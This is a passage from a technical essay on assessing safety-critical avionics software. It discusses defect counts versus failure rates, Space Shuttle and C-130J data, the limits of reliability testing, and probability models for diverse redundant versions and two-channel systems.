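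Both Australian cases involved late changes, and the JetBlue one probably did too. After a change, engineers normally repeat the old tests to check that nothing else has broken. Those tests could not find a problem that the old design never had, as with the A330's filter, or one that the old version had suppressed, as with the 777. An assessor should therefore ask what new states the change creates and what protection the replaced code provided, even by accident. This matters most near the end of a project, when there is pressure to accept a small correction with little testing.

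Filters that hold, average or discard data before the computers compare it need particular attention, because an error at that point can reach every channel. The A330's flight computers read the angle of attack every 40 milliseconds. If a tester tries two spikes, each lasting 1 to 25 readings, and starts the second 1 to 50 readings after the first, there are 31,250 combinations. At three seconds each, a simulator could run them all in about 26 hours, and many would place the second spike at the moment when the filter stopped comparing values.

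An assessor can also look for failures that redundancy has hidden by asking how long an aircraft may fly with a failed part, whether the software still recognises the failure after a restart, and what happens when the next part fails. Reused code, late changes and complicated filters are reasons to investigate further, but they don't show that a system has a defect, because many safe systems contain them too.

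## Measuring how many defects remain

Accident investigations reveal only the defects that caused trouble. To judge how many others remain, engineers can count defects or failures, but they cannot work out either number from the other.

### Defects per thousand lines and failures per hour

Defect density is the number of defects in a program divided by its length, usually in thousands of lines. Failure rate is how often the program behaves wrongly in use, usually per hour. If operation triggers defect 1 on average λ₁ times an hour, defect 2 λ₂ times an hour, and so on up to defect N, then

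defect density = N ÷ thousands of lines

failure rate ≈ λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_N

The density treats every defect alike, but one easily triggered defect can make up nearly all of the failure rate. Here are two imaginary programs of 100,000 lines:

| | Defects | How often each causes a failure | Defects per thousand lines | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 10 | Once in 10 million hours | 0.1 | 1 in a million |
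| Program B | 1 | Once in 1,000 hours | 0.01 | 1 in a thousand |

Program B has a tenth of the defect density and fails a thousand times as often.

Real programs also have a few defects that cause frequent failures and others that cause rare ones. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reprints data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who recorded how often programs failed as programmers corrected bugs one at a time. At the first recorded stage, one program failed on 98 per cent of inputs. Two corrections later, it failed on 0.26 per cent, a reduction by a factor of nearly 380. The next three corrections together reduced the failure rate by only a further factor of 3.4, to 0.08 per cent.

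In trend lines fitted to the experiment's six programs, each new bug found caused failures between 1.7 and 37 times less often than the one before. Testing tends to find the easily triggered defects first, so a team could halve the number of remaining defects late in a project and hardly change the failure rate.

Projects use defect density because they can calculate it from their own records before the software has flown. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) describes how the Space Shuttle project used it to predict quality, assuming that defect density is proportional to failure rate. This assumption is plausible when one team keeps changing one program in the same way, because the mix of rarely and frequently triggered defects may stay about the same. Defect density is a poor way to compare programs from different companies.

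### Defects in the Space Shuttle's main program

The program that ran on the Shuttle's four main computers has unusually good public records. By the early 1990s it had about 420,000 lines of code, and about 275 people supported its development.

*Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) gives error counts from a former tester on the project. Before the first flight in April 1981, the project confirmed 2,764 errors in 16 major releases to test laboratories, crew simulators and the vehicle. When Challenger was lost in January 1986, the software still contained more than 300 errors that took up to 25 more years to find.

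| Period | Errors | Approximate density |
|---|---|---|
| Found before the first flight | 2,764 | 6.6 per thousand lines |
| Still present in January 1986, found later | More than 300 | 0.7 per thousand lines |
| A later five-year average for new releases | Not given | Less than 0.1 per thousand changed lines |

The first two densities are rough because they use the program's length in the early 1990s. The last one is per thousand changed lines, not per thousand lines of the whole program. If a release changed 20,000 lines, a density of 0.1 would mean two new defects, in addition to any old ones in the other 400,000 lines. The figure of 300 is a minimum because it leaves out errors that nobody had found when the Shuttle retired.

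Testing time was scarce in the early years. Orr once had to check a six-hour calibration procedure that took 18 hours to run on the test equipment. Access was limited to three hours each weekend, so a single run took six or seven weeks.

Most of the errors could not have destroyed the Shuttle. Among those found in the ascent and re-entry software after the first flight, about 1 in 50 could have. Applying that share to the earlier errors gives about 55 before the first flight, although Orr suspects that the share was higher in the early releases. Four of the dangerous errors that reached the launch pad or flew had very different triggers:

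| What would have gone wrong | What had to happen first | Orr's estimate of the probability | Missions exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the main computers lock up | The computers detect a third engine failure 0.91 to 1.42 seconds after the second | Less than 1 in 240 | 1 |
| The commands that separate the boosters have the wrong timing | Two routines run in the same computing cycle | 1 in 6 | None, but one launch attempt |
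| The control jets get no fuel | The abort mode changes within 1.5 seconds of a switch between fuel tanks | Less than 1 in 240 | 24 |
| The program mishandles an invalid port number | An astronaut makes an entry error | About 1 in 1,000, perhaps zero | 14 |

A defect count gives these four errors equal weight, although the booster error was at least 40 times as likely to cause harm as the one above it. The booster error had built up through changes made since the first flight. It never reached flight because the computers stopped a launch on 26 June 1984, six seconds before lift-off, for another reason. Engineers noticed the error in July but believed the equipment receiving the commands would tolerate it. A test in late August showed that it would not, and NASA halted preparations hours before the next launch attempt to correct the software.

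The backup computer took over successfully when the lock-up occurred in a simulator. The backup would not have helped with the fuel error, which had flown on 24 missions before testers found it in March 1986. After Challenger, the team searched the program for errors like the ones it knew about. After flights resumed in 1988, nobody found another crew-threatening error that had already flown.

The software errors left at a Space Shuttle launch included both undiscovered ones and known ones that NASA had decided not to correct yet. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), managers could issue a waiver that accepted a known error as a tolerable risk.

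### The C-130J study

The closest thing to a direct measurement of the defects remaining in DO-178B software comes from the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport that also went through civil certification. Britain's defence ministry, its first customer, required static analysis of the software as well as the usual DO-178B work. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems examined the level A and B programs in 1995 and 1996.

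German and Mooney (2001), in *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt*, drew on this kind of work for the defence ministry, and German published a table of results two years later. Daniels (2014), in *OpenSSL Bug*, a mailing-list message, reproduces it. The analysts recorded "anomalies", which ranged from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. These are the numbers per thousand lines:

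| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (code generated by a tool) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (code generated by a tool) |
| PL/M | – | 20 | – |
| Lucol | – | 12.5 | – |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. The analysts found no significant difference between level A and level B.

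That last result has had some influence. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) treated the programs as already certified. Because MC/DC is the main extra requirement at level A, the council suggested that MC/DC does not much improve the chance of finding the serious defects that remain. *SPARK*, a brochure from Praxis Critical Systems, which sold the SPARK tools, also says the analysis took place after certification and found significant safety-critical errors in level A code.

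Daniels, who led one of the Lloyd's Register teams, disputes this. Because of the schedule, many programs arrived for static analysis before their formal verification, and some were very immature. Daniels personally analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines. Its design did not meet its requirements, and its code did not match its design. In *Thorough Test Suite?*, a discussion on the same mailing list, Daniels (2019) adds that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had given the work to a single contractor. An FAA designee rejected the program, and Lockheed bought a replacement elsewhere.

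In the same discussion, Chapman (2019), whose colleagues had worked on the aircraft's mission computer, asked whether all of the code had gone untested or only the parts Daniels had seen, and whether those parts were the level A and B programs that German had compared. Daniels replied that Lloyd's Register had analysed about half of the software, but that Daniels had also known about Aerosystems' work on the rest. Daniels added that some programs might have completed DO-178B verification, but most had not. This largely answers the first question. The second remains open because the published figures do not separate verified programs from unverified ones.

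Daniels's account is more convincing than the brochure's because it is first-hand and explains the extraordinary figure of 500. If it is right, the comparison of levels is very weak evidence about MC/DC, because two groups of programs that have not yet undergone the tests the rules require should look much the same, whatever those tests are. The table also gives no basis for estimating how many defects certified software contains.

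The differences between languages are harder to dismiss, but their size is uncertain. Praxis reports that SPARK code had a tenth of the error rate of Ada code, which had a tenth of the error rate of C code. In German's table, the average for Ada is only about six times that for SPARK, and the lowest average for C is almost the same as Ada's. There was also only one SPARK program, and Ellims (2019) asked whether it did well because of the language or because it had better programmers. Daniels noted that suppliers differed even more than languages did, and that the best C programs had fewer anomalies than the worst Ada ones.

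### The service record

The accident record looks much better than the C-130J table. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that investigators had not attributed any hull loss in passenger service to software failure. A hull loss is an accident that destroys an aircraft or damages it beyond economic repair. Daniels called the result "comforting and surprising".

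Daniels repeated the claim on a mailing list on 26 October 2018, three days before Lion Air flight 610 crashed. Daniels and Tudor restated it in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), after both 737 MAX accidents, with 27,012 jets in service. The new wording is narrower, covering only hull losses in passenger service where software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements correctly.

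| Event | Why it does not count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Malaysia Airlines 777, 2005, and Qantas 72, 2008 | Neither aircraft was lost |
| Airbus A330 test flight, 1994 | It was not carrying passengers in airline service |
| A320 at Warsaw, 1993 | The software followed its requirements |
| A320 at São Paulo, 2007 | The software followed its requirements |
| 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | The software followed its requirements |

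At São Paulo, one of the aircraft's two thrust reversers was out of order, and the pilot pulled only one thrust lever into reverse. The requirements allowed the reversers to deploy only if both levers were at idle or reverse, and the aircraft ran off the runway. Daniels and Tudor call this requirement a contributing factor.

The 737 MAX accidents contradict the broad claim that software defects have never destroyed a passenger jet, because the FAA counts mistakes in requirements as errors and MCAS had a catastrophic one. They don't contradict the narrow claim, which is a fair way to judge DO-178C because that standard takes the system requirements as given. The safety researcher Peter Ladkin made much the same point in the October 2018 exchange quoted in *A small taste of what we're up against* (Daniels, 2018). When software obeys a bad specification and causes an accident, some people call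 it a software fault and others do not. Ladkin also limited the claim to public information and pointed to the two upsets near Australia as accidents that could have been much worse.

Pilots also prevent some software failures from becoming accidents. Daniels worries that the industry has relied on automation less than it thinks, because crews have been able to take over when the automation failed, as on the Malaysia Airlines 777. If crews become less practised at taking over, the same number of software failures could cause more accidents.

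### Which practices deserve the credit

Certified projects use reviews, tests, traceability and coverage analysis together, so there is no comparison group for judging the effect of any one of them. The National Research Council acknowledged in 2007 that avionics software had done well, but did not accept this as evidence that every process in DO-178B was necessary or cost-effective. It cited a survey in which 59 per cent of respondents said MC/DC rarely revealed errors and 12 per cent said it never did. The survey is weak evidence against MC/DC, because engineers who know their coverage will be measured may write better tests from the start.

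John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks DO-178B works partly because people carry it out diligently, but perhaps also because of factors outside the standard, namely experience, caution and a strong safety culture. Rushby fears that outsourcing could weaken these, and a supplier could then meet the same objectives but produce worse software.

Daniels has proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program, such as OpenSSL, to level D. A second team would verify it to level C, then do the extra work for levels B and A, counting the defects found and the effort spent at each step. This would be a useful start, although one program and two teams could not support a firm conclusion, and OpenSSL is not much like flight-control software. Daniels worries that companies trying to save money might drop an objective that matters, because nobody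 knows which ones do.

### Lesser defects in the 737 MAX

The record of destroyed aircraft leaves out defects that pilots can easily manage. In autumn 2026, one such defect delayed two new versions of the 737 MAX. It was in the flight-management software, which stores the planned route and helps guide the aircraft along it.

According to AirNav Radar's *FAA Reviews Software Issue on Boeing 737 MAX*, the defect is in versions 14 and 14.1. If pilots break off a precision approach and then change the programmed route, the aircraft may drop out of its automatic vertical navigation mode. CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* adds that this only happens if the autopilot is engaged during the approach. Boeing told airlines in August that pilots could temporarily lose automatic vertical guidance but could still fly and land using established procedures.

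*Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions* (Ostrower, 2026) reports that the Canadian airline WestJet encountered the problem in November 2024. On 2 October 2026, an FAA review board decided that the problem was not a safety risk because pilots keep full control and the cockpit indications are clear. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) also reports the decision. Before then, the review had delayed certification of the 737 MAX 10 and cast doubt on the first delivery of the MAX 7, since both depend on the latest software.

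Ostrower's sources described many other glitches in the newer software. US airlines had avoided it for years and kept a version nearly ten years old. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported in September that operators were refusing the latest version.

This is consistent with the good accident record, but it shows that we can infer little from that record about the total number of defects, and that some defects take months or years of airline flying to appear. The FAA's decision assumes that pilots will notice the change and respond correctly. That assumption is reasonable here, but the MCAS accidents show why such assumptions should be tested in a realistic cockpit.

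### How much testing can prove

Suppose engineers run a finished program for t hours under realistic conditions and it never fails. If its true failure rate is λ per hour, the probability of such a clean run is e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that is still believable at 99 per cent confidence, they set this probability to 1 per cent:

e^(−λt) = 0.01

λ = ln(100) ÷ t ≈ 4.6 ÷ t

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 1 per cent chance.

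| Hours without a failure | 99 per cent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 217 hours |
| 100,000 | 1 in 21,700 hours |
| 90 million (1,000 aircraft for 30 years) | 1 in 20 million hours |
| 4.6 billion | 1 in a billion hours |

One computer would need about 525,000 years to run for 4.6 billion hours, and a thousand would need 525 years. If all 27,000 jets in service flew 3,000 hours a year with the same program, they would take 57 years. At 95 per cent confidence, the requirement is still 3 billion hours. The general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 lists the same two totals for its strictest grade.

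After one failure during the test, the limit rises from 4.6 ÷ t to about 6.6 ÷ t. If the engineers then correct the defect, they have a new program. Daniels and Tudor point out that the count must normally start again, unless the engineers can show that the change does not affect the earlier results.

Engineers could save testing time by plotting how the failure rate falls as they remove defects, then extending the line. Butler and Finelli tried this with Nagel and Skrivan's data. They assumed a flight-control program that receives ten inputs a second and may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, which allows about three failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. For one program, which initially failed on 98 per cent of inputs, the line reached this target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The times for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000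 years, and even these estimates assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

Fast tests save time when a system acts rarely. Under the same target, a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight controls usually receive at least ten inputs a second, so engineers cannot shorten their testing this way.

A long service history also helps, but it has the same limits. No Shuttle was lost to a software error in 135 missions, which by itself shows only that the risk was below about 1 in 30 per mission. According to Orr, NASA estimated late in the programme that there was a 1 in 4,400 chance of a software error causing a catastrophe during ascent. NASA could reach this lower figure only by analysis, and it is still far above one in a billion.

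In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify only fairly modest claims of reliability. In 1993 Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued that even if engineers achieved extreme reliability, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They did not expect better statistics to solve this problem.

### Whether software has a failure rate at all

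Some engineers object to the whole calculation, arguing that software does not fail at random. A program given the same inputs in the same state always does the same thing. DO-178C offers no guidance on models that predict software reliability because its committee lacked confidence in the models' results.

One of Daniels and Tudor's examples is a program that adds 1 to a counter each time it runs and fails when the counter passes 65,535. It would work 65,535 times and then be certain to fail on the next run. Another is a program that mishandles 29 February. If someone started it on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. In both cases the probability of failure changes over time, but the usual formula assumes it stays constant.

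Butler and Finelli attribute the randomness to the inputs. They accept that a program is either correct or incorrect, but nobody can fully predict the sequence of inputs it will receive. The runway routine described earlier always fails at Amsterdam, but an airline that knows how often it flies there can work out how often the routine will fail. Ladkin and Littlewood defended the same position in a 2016 paper that Daniels and Tudor criticise.

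In the leap-year example, the formula's limit is correct on average for a single copy of the program. A clean run of 35,040 hours supports a limit of about one failure in 7,600 hours, and the program actually fails about once in 35,000 hours, although the average does not apply on 29 February, when failure is certain. The formula is much more misleading for a fleet. A thousand copies running over the same four years would build up 35 million clean hours, which would seem to support a limit of one failure in 7.6 million hours. All thousand copies would then fail on the same day, because they had all run through the same dates and their hours were not statistically independent.

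The objection is therefore valid for many claims based on service history, but it does not show that software failure rates are meaningless. Testers have to reproduce the conditions that matter in service, including long periods without a restart, unusual dates and failed sensors. Daniels and Tudor themselves accept that the usual assumption may hold for a simple interlock with no memory of earlier inputs. The ground spoiler lock could be designed that way.

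Measuring a failure rate can be worthwhile when the target is modest. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in all, so engineers who only follow a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. For extreme targets, the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Ladkin (2005) recommended giving up claims of ultra-low rates of dangerous failure that nobody can demonstrate.

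They still disagree about whether the present system is good enough without such a number. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that aviation's reliance on other grounds "falls far short of providing the assurance needed". Daniels and Tudor answer that nearly 30 years of service have since shown the DO-178B and DO-178C objectives to be sufficient. That record is good evidence about the kinds of aircraft and companies that produced it, but weaker evidence about a new supplier, such as the one whose C program for the C-130J had 500 anomalies per thousand lines even though it was supposedly being developed to level B.

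## Calculating the combined effect of the defences

Nobody can test software for long enough to confirm a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so engineers have to calculate it from things they can measure, such as how often one version fails or how many defects one review misses. Multiplying those figures gives the right answer only if the failures or misses are statistically independent.

### Hard inputs make versions fail together

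Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that versions can be expected to fail together even when their teams have no contact. They imagined all the programs that teams might write from one specification, some more likely than others. For any input x, let q(x) be the probability that a version picked at random from these programs fails on x. If one team in ten would mishandle a landing on one landing-gear leg, q is 0.1 for that input.

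Two teams that work separately are like two random picks, so both versions fail on x with probability q(x) × q(x). Writing E[ ] for the average over all the inputs that occur in service,

P(one version fails) = E[q]

P(both versions fail) = E[q²] = E[q]² + Var(q)

The second line uses the definition of variance, Var(q) = E[q²] − E[q]², where E[q]² is the result under statistical independence. The variance measures how much q differs between inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in a real program.

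Suppose q, the probability that a version fails on a given input, is 0.1 for 1 per cent of inputs and zero for the rest. One version then fails on 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 input in 1,000. Two versions fail together on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 input in 10,000, whereas the rate would be 1 in a million if their failures were statistically independent. If the first version fails, the input must be among the 1 per cent that can cause failures, so the second version's chance of failing rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

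Voting among three of these versions gives a wrong result on 2.8 inputs in 10,000, only 3.6 times better than one version. In Ron and colleagues' experiment with coding agents, a shared geometric mistake similarly limited the gain from voting to a factor of about three.

In Eckhardt and Lee's example, 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures, and each of the others causes at most a tenth of versions to fail. A single version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but if failures were statistically independent, the factor would be more than 100,000. Reaching one failure in a billion would take 17 versions, rather than the five needed under independence. If 60 per cent of teams would get an input wrong, adding versions makes a wrong majority more likely.

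These results are averages over all the pairs or groups of programs that a project might have produced. Two particular programs may share no failures, as happened with one pair in the Hong Kong experiment. A project cannot work out Var(q) from its own programs, because the calculation needs many versions and the project has only two or three.

Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar reasoning to redundant hardware, where the probability of failure varies with operating conditions. If two computers are both more likely to fail in a hot equipment bay, they will fail together more often than they would if they failed independently at the same average rates.

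### Versions made by different methods

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own hard inputs, so there are two functions, q_A and q_B:

P(both versions fail) = E[q_A] × E[q_B] + Cov(q_A, q_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

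Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard for each method, and a tenth of the method's versions fail on each hard input. If the two methods have the same hard inputs, a version from one and a version from the other fail together on 1 input in 10,000, as before. If half of the hard inputs are the same, they fail together on 1 in 20,000. If none are the same, they never fail together, which is better than if their failures were statistically independent.

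In tests of the early reactor-protection programs, Bishop found that some pairs of mistakes caused failures together far more often than independence predicts, while other pairs never did. In the pairs that never did, one mistake always produced a wrong 1 and the other a wrong 0, so at least one program was always correct because the right answer cannot be both 0 and 1.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project. They still recommended different methods, because if two methods are equally good, mixing them should give fewer joint failures than using either one twice. This holds for a system that fails only when both versions fail. With two-out-of-three voting, three different methods can do worse than one method used three times, at least in constructed cases.

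The benefit of using two methods can also disappear if the second is less reliable. If each method A version fails on a tenth of method A's hard inputs and each method B version fails on a fifth of them, an A version and a B version fail together twice as often as two A versions.

Popov and Littlewood point out in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* that testing makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. If a project runs the same tests on every version, the defects left in each are the ones those tests miss.

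### The same algebra for reviews and tests

Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, applied this reasoning to checks on a single program. Instead of an input x, they considered a defect i, and instead of q(x), the probability m(i) that a check misses that defect. The share of defects that get past two checks is

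the same kind of check twice: E[m]² + Var(m)

one check of kind A and one of kind B: E[m_A] × E[m_B] + Cov(m_A, m_B)

Unless every defect is equally hard to find, repeating a check is always less effective than it would be if the repetitions were statistically independent. Using two different kinds of check can be more effective than independence would imply.

The researchers tried this on data from an experiment in railway signalling. Computer science students looked for eight planted mistakes in each of two programs. The final data covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested the programs. From the share of students who missed each mistake, the researchers calculated what pairs of checks would miss:

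| Checks | Missed in program 1 (%) | Missed in program 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 41.2 | 44.0 |
| One round of testing | 47.2 | 49.3 |
| Two readings | 23.5 | 25.3 |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2 | 32.9 |
| One reading and one round of testing | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| The same, if misses were statistically independent | 19.4 | 21.7 |

Testing was a weaker check than reading on both programs, but one reading plus testing left fewer mistakes than two readings. In program 2, one mistake got past 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of readers, and another got past 81 per cent of readers but only 28 per cent of testers. Readers missed 70 per cent of the mistakes in the labels that describe a train's route over sections of track, while testers missed 29 per cent. For the other mistakes, readers missed 33 per cent and testers 55 per cent.

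An experiment with students and sixteen planted mistakes is too limited to show how much professional reviews and tests overlap. But its division of the mistakes into two types suggests a way to apply such data to a new program, by estimating how many defects of each type the program has. For a program in which half the mistakes concern route labels, the researchers calculated that two rounds of testing would miss 19.2 per cent of mistakes, slightly fewer than the 19.4 per cent missed by one reading and one round of testing. That result is doubtful, because the method treats all mistakes of one type as equally hard to find and so overstates the benefit of repeating a check. On the original data, it gave 24.5 per cent for two rounds of testing, whereas the full calculation gave 30.6 per cent.

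### Four checks and 1,000 defects

Suppose a program has 1,000 defects and goes through four checks, each of which would miss 40 per cent of them. If the misses are statistically independent, about 26 defects survive (1,000 × 0.4⁴).

Now suppose 100 of the defects are hard to find, and each check misses such a defect nine times in ten. To keep the average miss rate at 40 per cent, each check must miss 34.4 per cent of the other 900.

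hard defects that survive: 100 × 0.9⁴ = 65.6

other defects that survive: 900 × 0.344⁴ = 12.7

About 78 defects survive, three times as many as before, and 66 of them are hard ones. Each check would have the same average miss rate in both cases, so a manager who looked only at those averages would see no difference.

The manager can now add a fifth check:

| Fifth check | Defects left |
|---|---|
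| None | 78 |
| Another of the same kind | 63 |
| A different kind that misses 60 per cent of hard and easy defects alike | 47 |
| A different kind that misses 40 per cent of hard and easy defects alike | 31 |

Another check of the same kind finds only 19 per cent of the remaining defects, because most of them are hard to find. A different kind of check is better if it finds more than 19 per cent of them, even if it would do badly on an unchecked program. For example, if a flight-control program has already had several code reviews, testing it with simulated sensor failures could find more of the remaining defects than another review would.

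Varying the checks from the start works even better. If a project uses two kinds of check twice each, and each kind has its own 100 hard defects, about 30 defects survive instead of 78. With four kinds, each with a different 100 hard defects, about 23 survive. This is slightly fewer than would survive if the checks were statistically independent, because a defect that is hard for one check to find is easy for the other three.

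Littlewood and colleagues proved that if several kinds of check are equally effective for the same effort, both singly and in combination, a project should use all of them and divide the effort as evenly as possible. For example, five checks of three kinds should be split 2, 2 and 1 instead of 3, 1 and 1. Real checks are seldom equally effective, but managers can give more time to a weaker one to bring it closer to the others.

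The number of surviving defects also does not determine the failure rate, since the 66 hard ones might cause failures often or almost never. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with each defect weighted by how often it causes a failure, and found the same pattern.

### A complex channel beside a simple one

An assessor cannot apply the formula for two versions to a particular aircraft, because nobody knows the covariance. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a method that avoids this problem for a system with one complex channel and one very simple one.

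The idea came from the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. Either of its two protection systems could shut down the reactor. The main system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it had no defects. That claim was more believable for the backup, which used simple hard-wired circuits.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a given occasion, and let p_B be the probability that B has any defect that could ever make it fail. The argument has three steps:

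1. Both channels can fail together only if A fails and B has a defect, because B never fails if it has none.
2. Nobody knows how often a defective B would fail on the same occasions as A, so assume the worst, that it always does.
3. B either has a defect or does not, and this stays the same from one occasion to the next. Once p_A and p_B are known, A's failure on a particular occasion therefore gives no further information about whether B has a defect, and the two probabilities multiply.

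P(both channels fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

The third step does not work with the failure probabilities of two ordinary versions, because a failure of version A suggests that the input is hard, which makes version B more likely to fail on it too.

Suppose the ground spoiler controller wrongly commands the panels up once in 100,000 flight hours, and the lock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a defect that could let them rise. The panels would then rise in flight at most once in 100 million hours, leaving aside anything that could defeat both units. This favours developing the simple lock at level A and the complex controller at level C, which the rules for dividing a catastrophic function allow if the two are independent in the required ways. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that their result could help provide a mathematical basis for such rules.

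The figure of once in 100 million hours is an average over two possibilities. There is a 999 in 1,000 chance that the lock has no such defect and always stops the panels from rising. In the remaining 1 in 1,000 case, every aircraft in the fleet has a defective lock, and the panels could rise as often as once in 100,000 hours. Flying more aircraft with the same lock does not average out this risk.

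### What the result assumes

The formula applies only if one working channel is enough to keep the system safe and the channels have little else in common. "No defect" must also mean that B always does what safety requires, so a program that correctly implements a bad requirement does not count as defect-free.

Assessors also have to allow for being wrong about both channels at once. If A fails in testing because someone misunderstood the system, they may reasonably start to doubt B as well. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for anything that could defeat both channels, and assume that both would then fail every time:

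P(both channels fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

If p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, the limit is about 2 in 100,000, half of which comes from C.

A simple channel also adds a danger if it can act when it should not. On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 rolled at more than 40 degrees per second during a series of stalls. A monitor treated the accurate roll data as a sign of a fault and reset part of the electronics, which made the pilots' main displays go blank for a while. The monitor met its requirements, so proving its code correct against them would not have prevented this.

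Designers must also choose carefully what the simple channel checks. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate unit monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored that unit's alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight.

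### The probability of having no defects

The second number, p_B, is hard to estimate. Measuring it directly would require many simple channels made in the same way, and knowing which of them had no defects. Littlewood and Rushby think values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible for simple, thoroughly verified software, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities.

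A proof that channel B's program meets its specification is good evidence that the channel has no defects, although the specification may be wrong. Long testing without a failure also helps. A single failure caused by B's design would prove that the channel has a defect, and the manufacturer would have to replace it or stop claiming that it has none. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extended the approach in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* to a channel that is "quasi-perfect" instead of completely free of defects.

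Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, consider p_A the easiest number to estimate and C the hardest, because people are poor at judging how strongly two uncertain things are connected. They looked for limits that need only separate judgements about each channel. One rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that p_B is below 1 in 10,000, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the system fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million occasions.

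An assessor's remaining doubt about a claim can matter more than the claim. Suppose an assessor is 95 per cent sure that A's probability of failure is below 1 in 100,000, and equally sure that B's probability of having a defect is below 1 in 100. Littlewood and Povyakalo calculate that the average probability of both failing together could still be about 1 in 20, because the assessor has not ruled out a 5 per cent chance that A always fails and B has a defect. If the assessor is also certain that A's probability is below 1 in 1,000 and B's is below 1 in 10, their formula gives a limit of about 5 in a million. Evidence that rules out very bad values is therefore worth finding, even if it does not improve the best estimate.

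### Reporting a range

An assessor should say where each number came from:

| Input | How an assessor can get it | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of one version or channel | Realistic tests or service records | Measured, if the claimed rate is modest |
| How much the failures of two versions overlap | Experiments with many versions; tests of the actual pair | Mostly judged |
| Share of defects a check misses | Planted defects; defects found later | Partly measured |
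| How much the misses of two checks overlap | Running both on the same uncorrected program | Partly measured |
| Probability that a simple channel has a defect | Proofs, tests and the record of similar channels | Judged |
| Probability of a cause that defeats both channels | Common mode analysis and past incidents | Judged |

Projects usually correct the defects found by one check before starting the next, so they can't tell which of those defects the second check would also have found. To measure this overlap, a project could run both checks on a sample of the code before correcting anything. This would still not reveal the defects that both checks missed, so it also helps to plant known defects in the code and to record defects discovered later.

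Without evidence about how much their misses overlap, the four checks that each miss 400 of 1,000 defects could together miss anywhere from none to 400. Reporting only the figure of 26 would hide this range. It would be more useful to report that 26 defects survive if the misses are statistically independent and 78 survive if a tenth of the defects are hard for every check, and to explain which case the project's records support.

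An assessor can do the same for two channels. In this table, p_A stays at 1 in 1,000 and the two judged numbers vary. Littlewood and Rushby think C could plausibly be as low as 1 in 10 million, but suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious choice.

| Probability C of a common cause | Limit if p_B is 1 in 100 | Limit if p_B is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 20 in a million | 10.1 in a million |
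| 1 in 10 million | 10.1 in a million | 0.2 in a million |

Improving either number alone by a factor of 100 only halves the limit, while improving both reduces it by a factor of 100. An assessor who starts in the top left corner will therefore gain little from spending more on proving the simple channel correct until someone also looks harder for shared sensors, power supplies and requirements.

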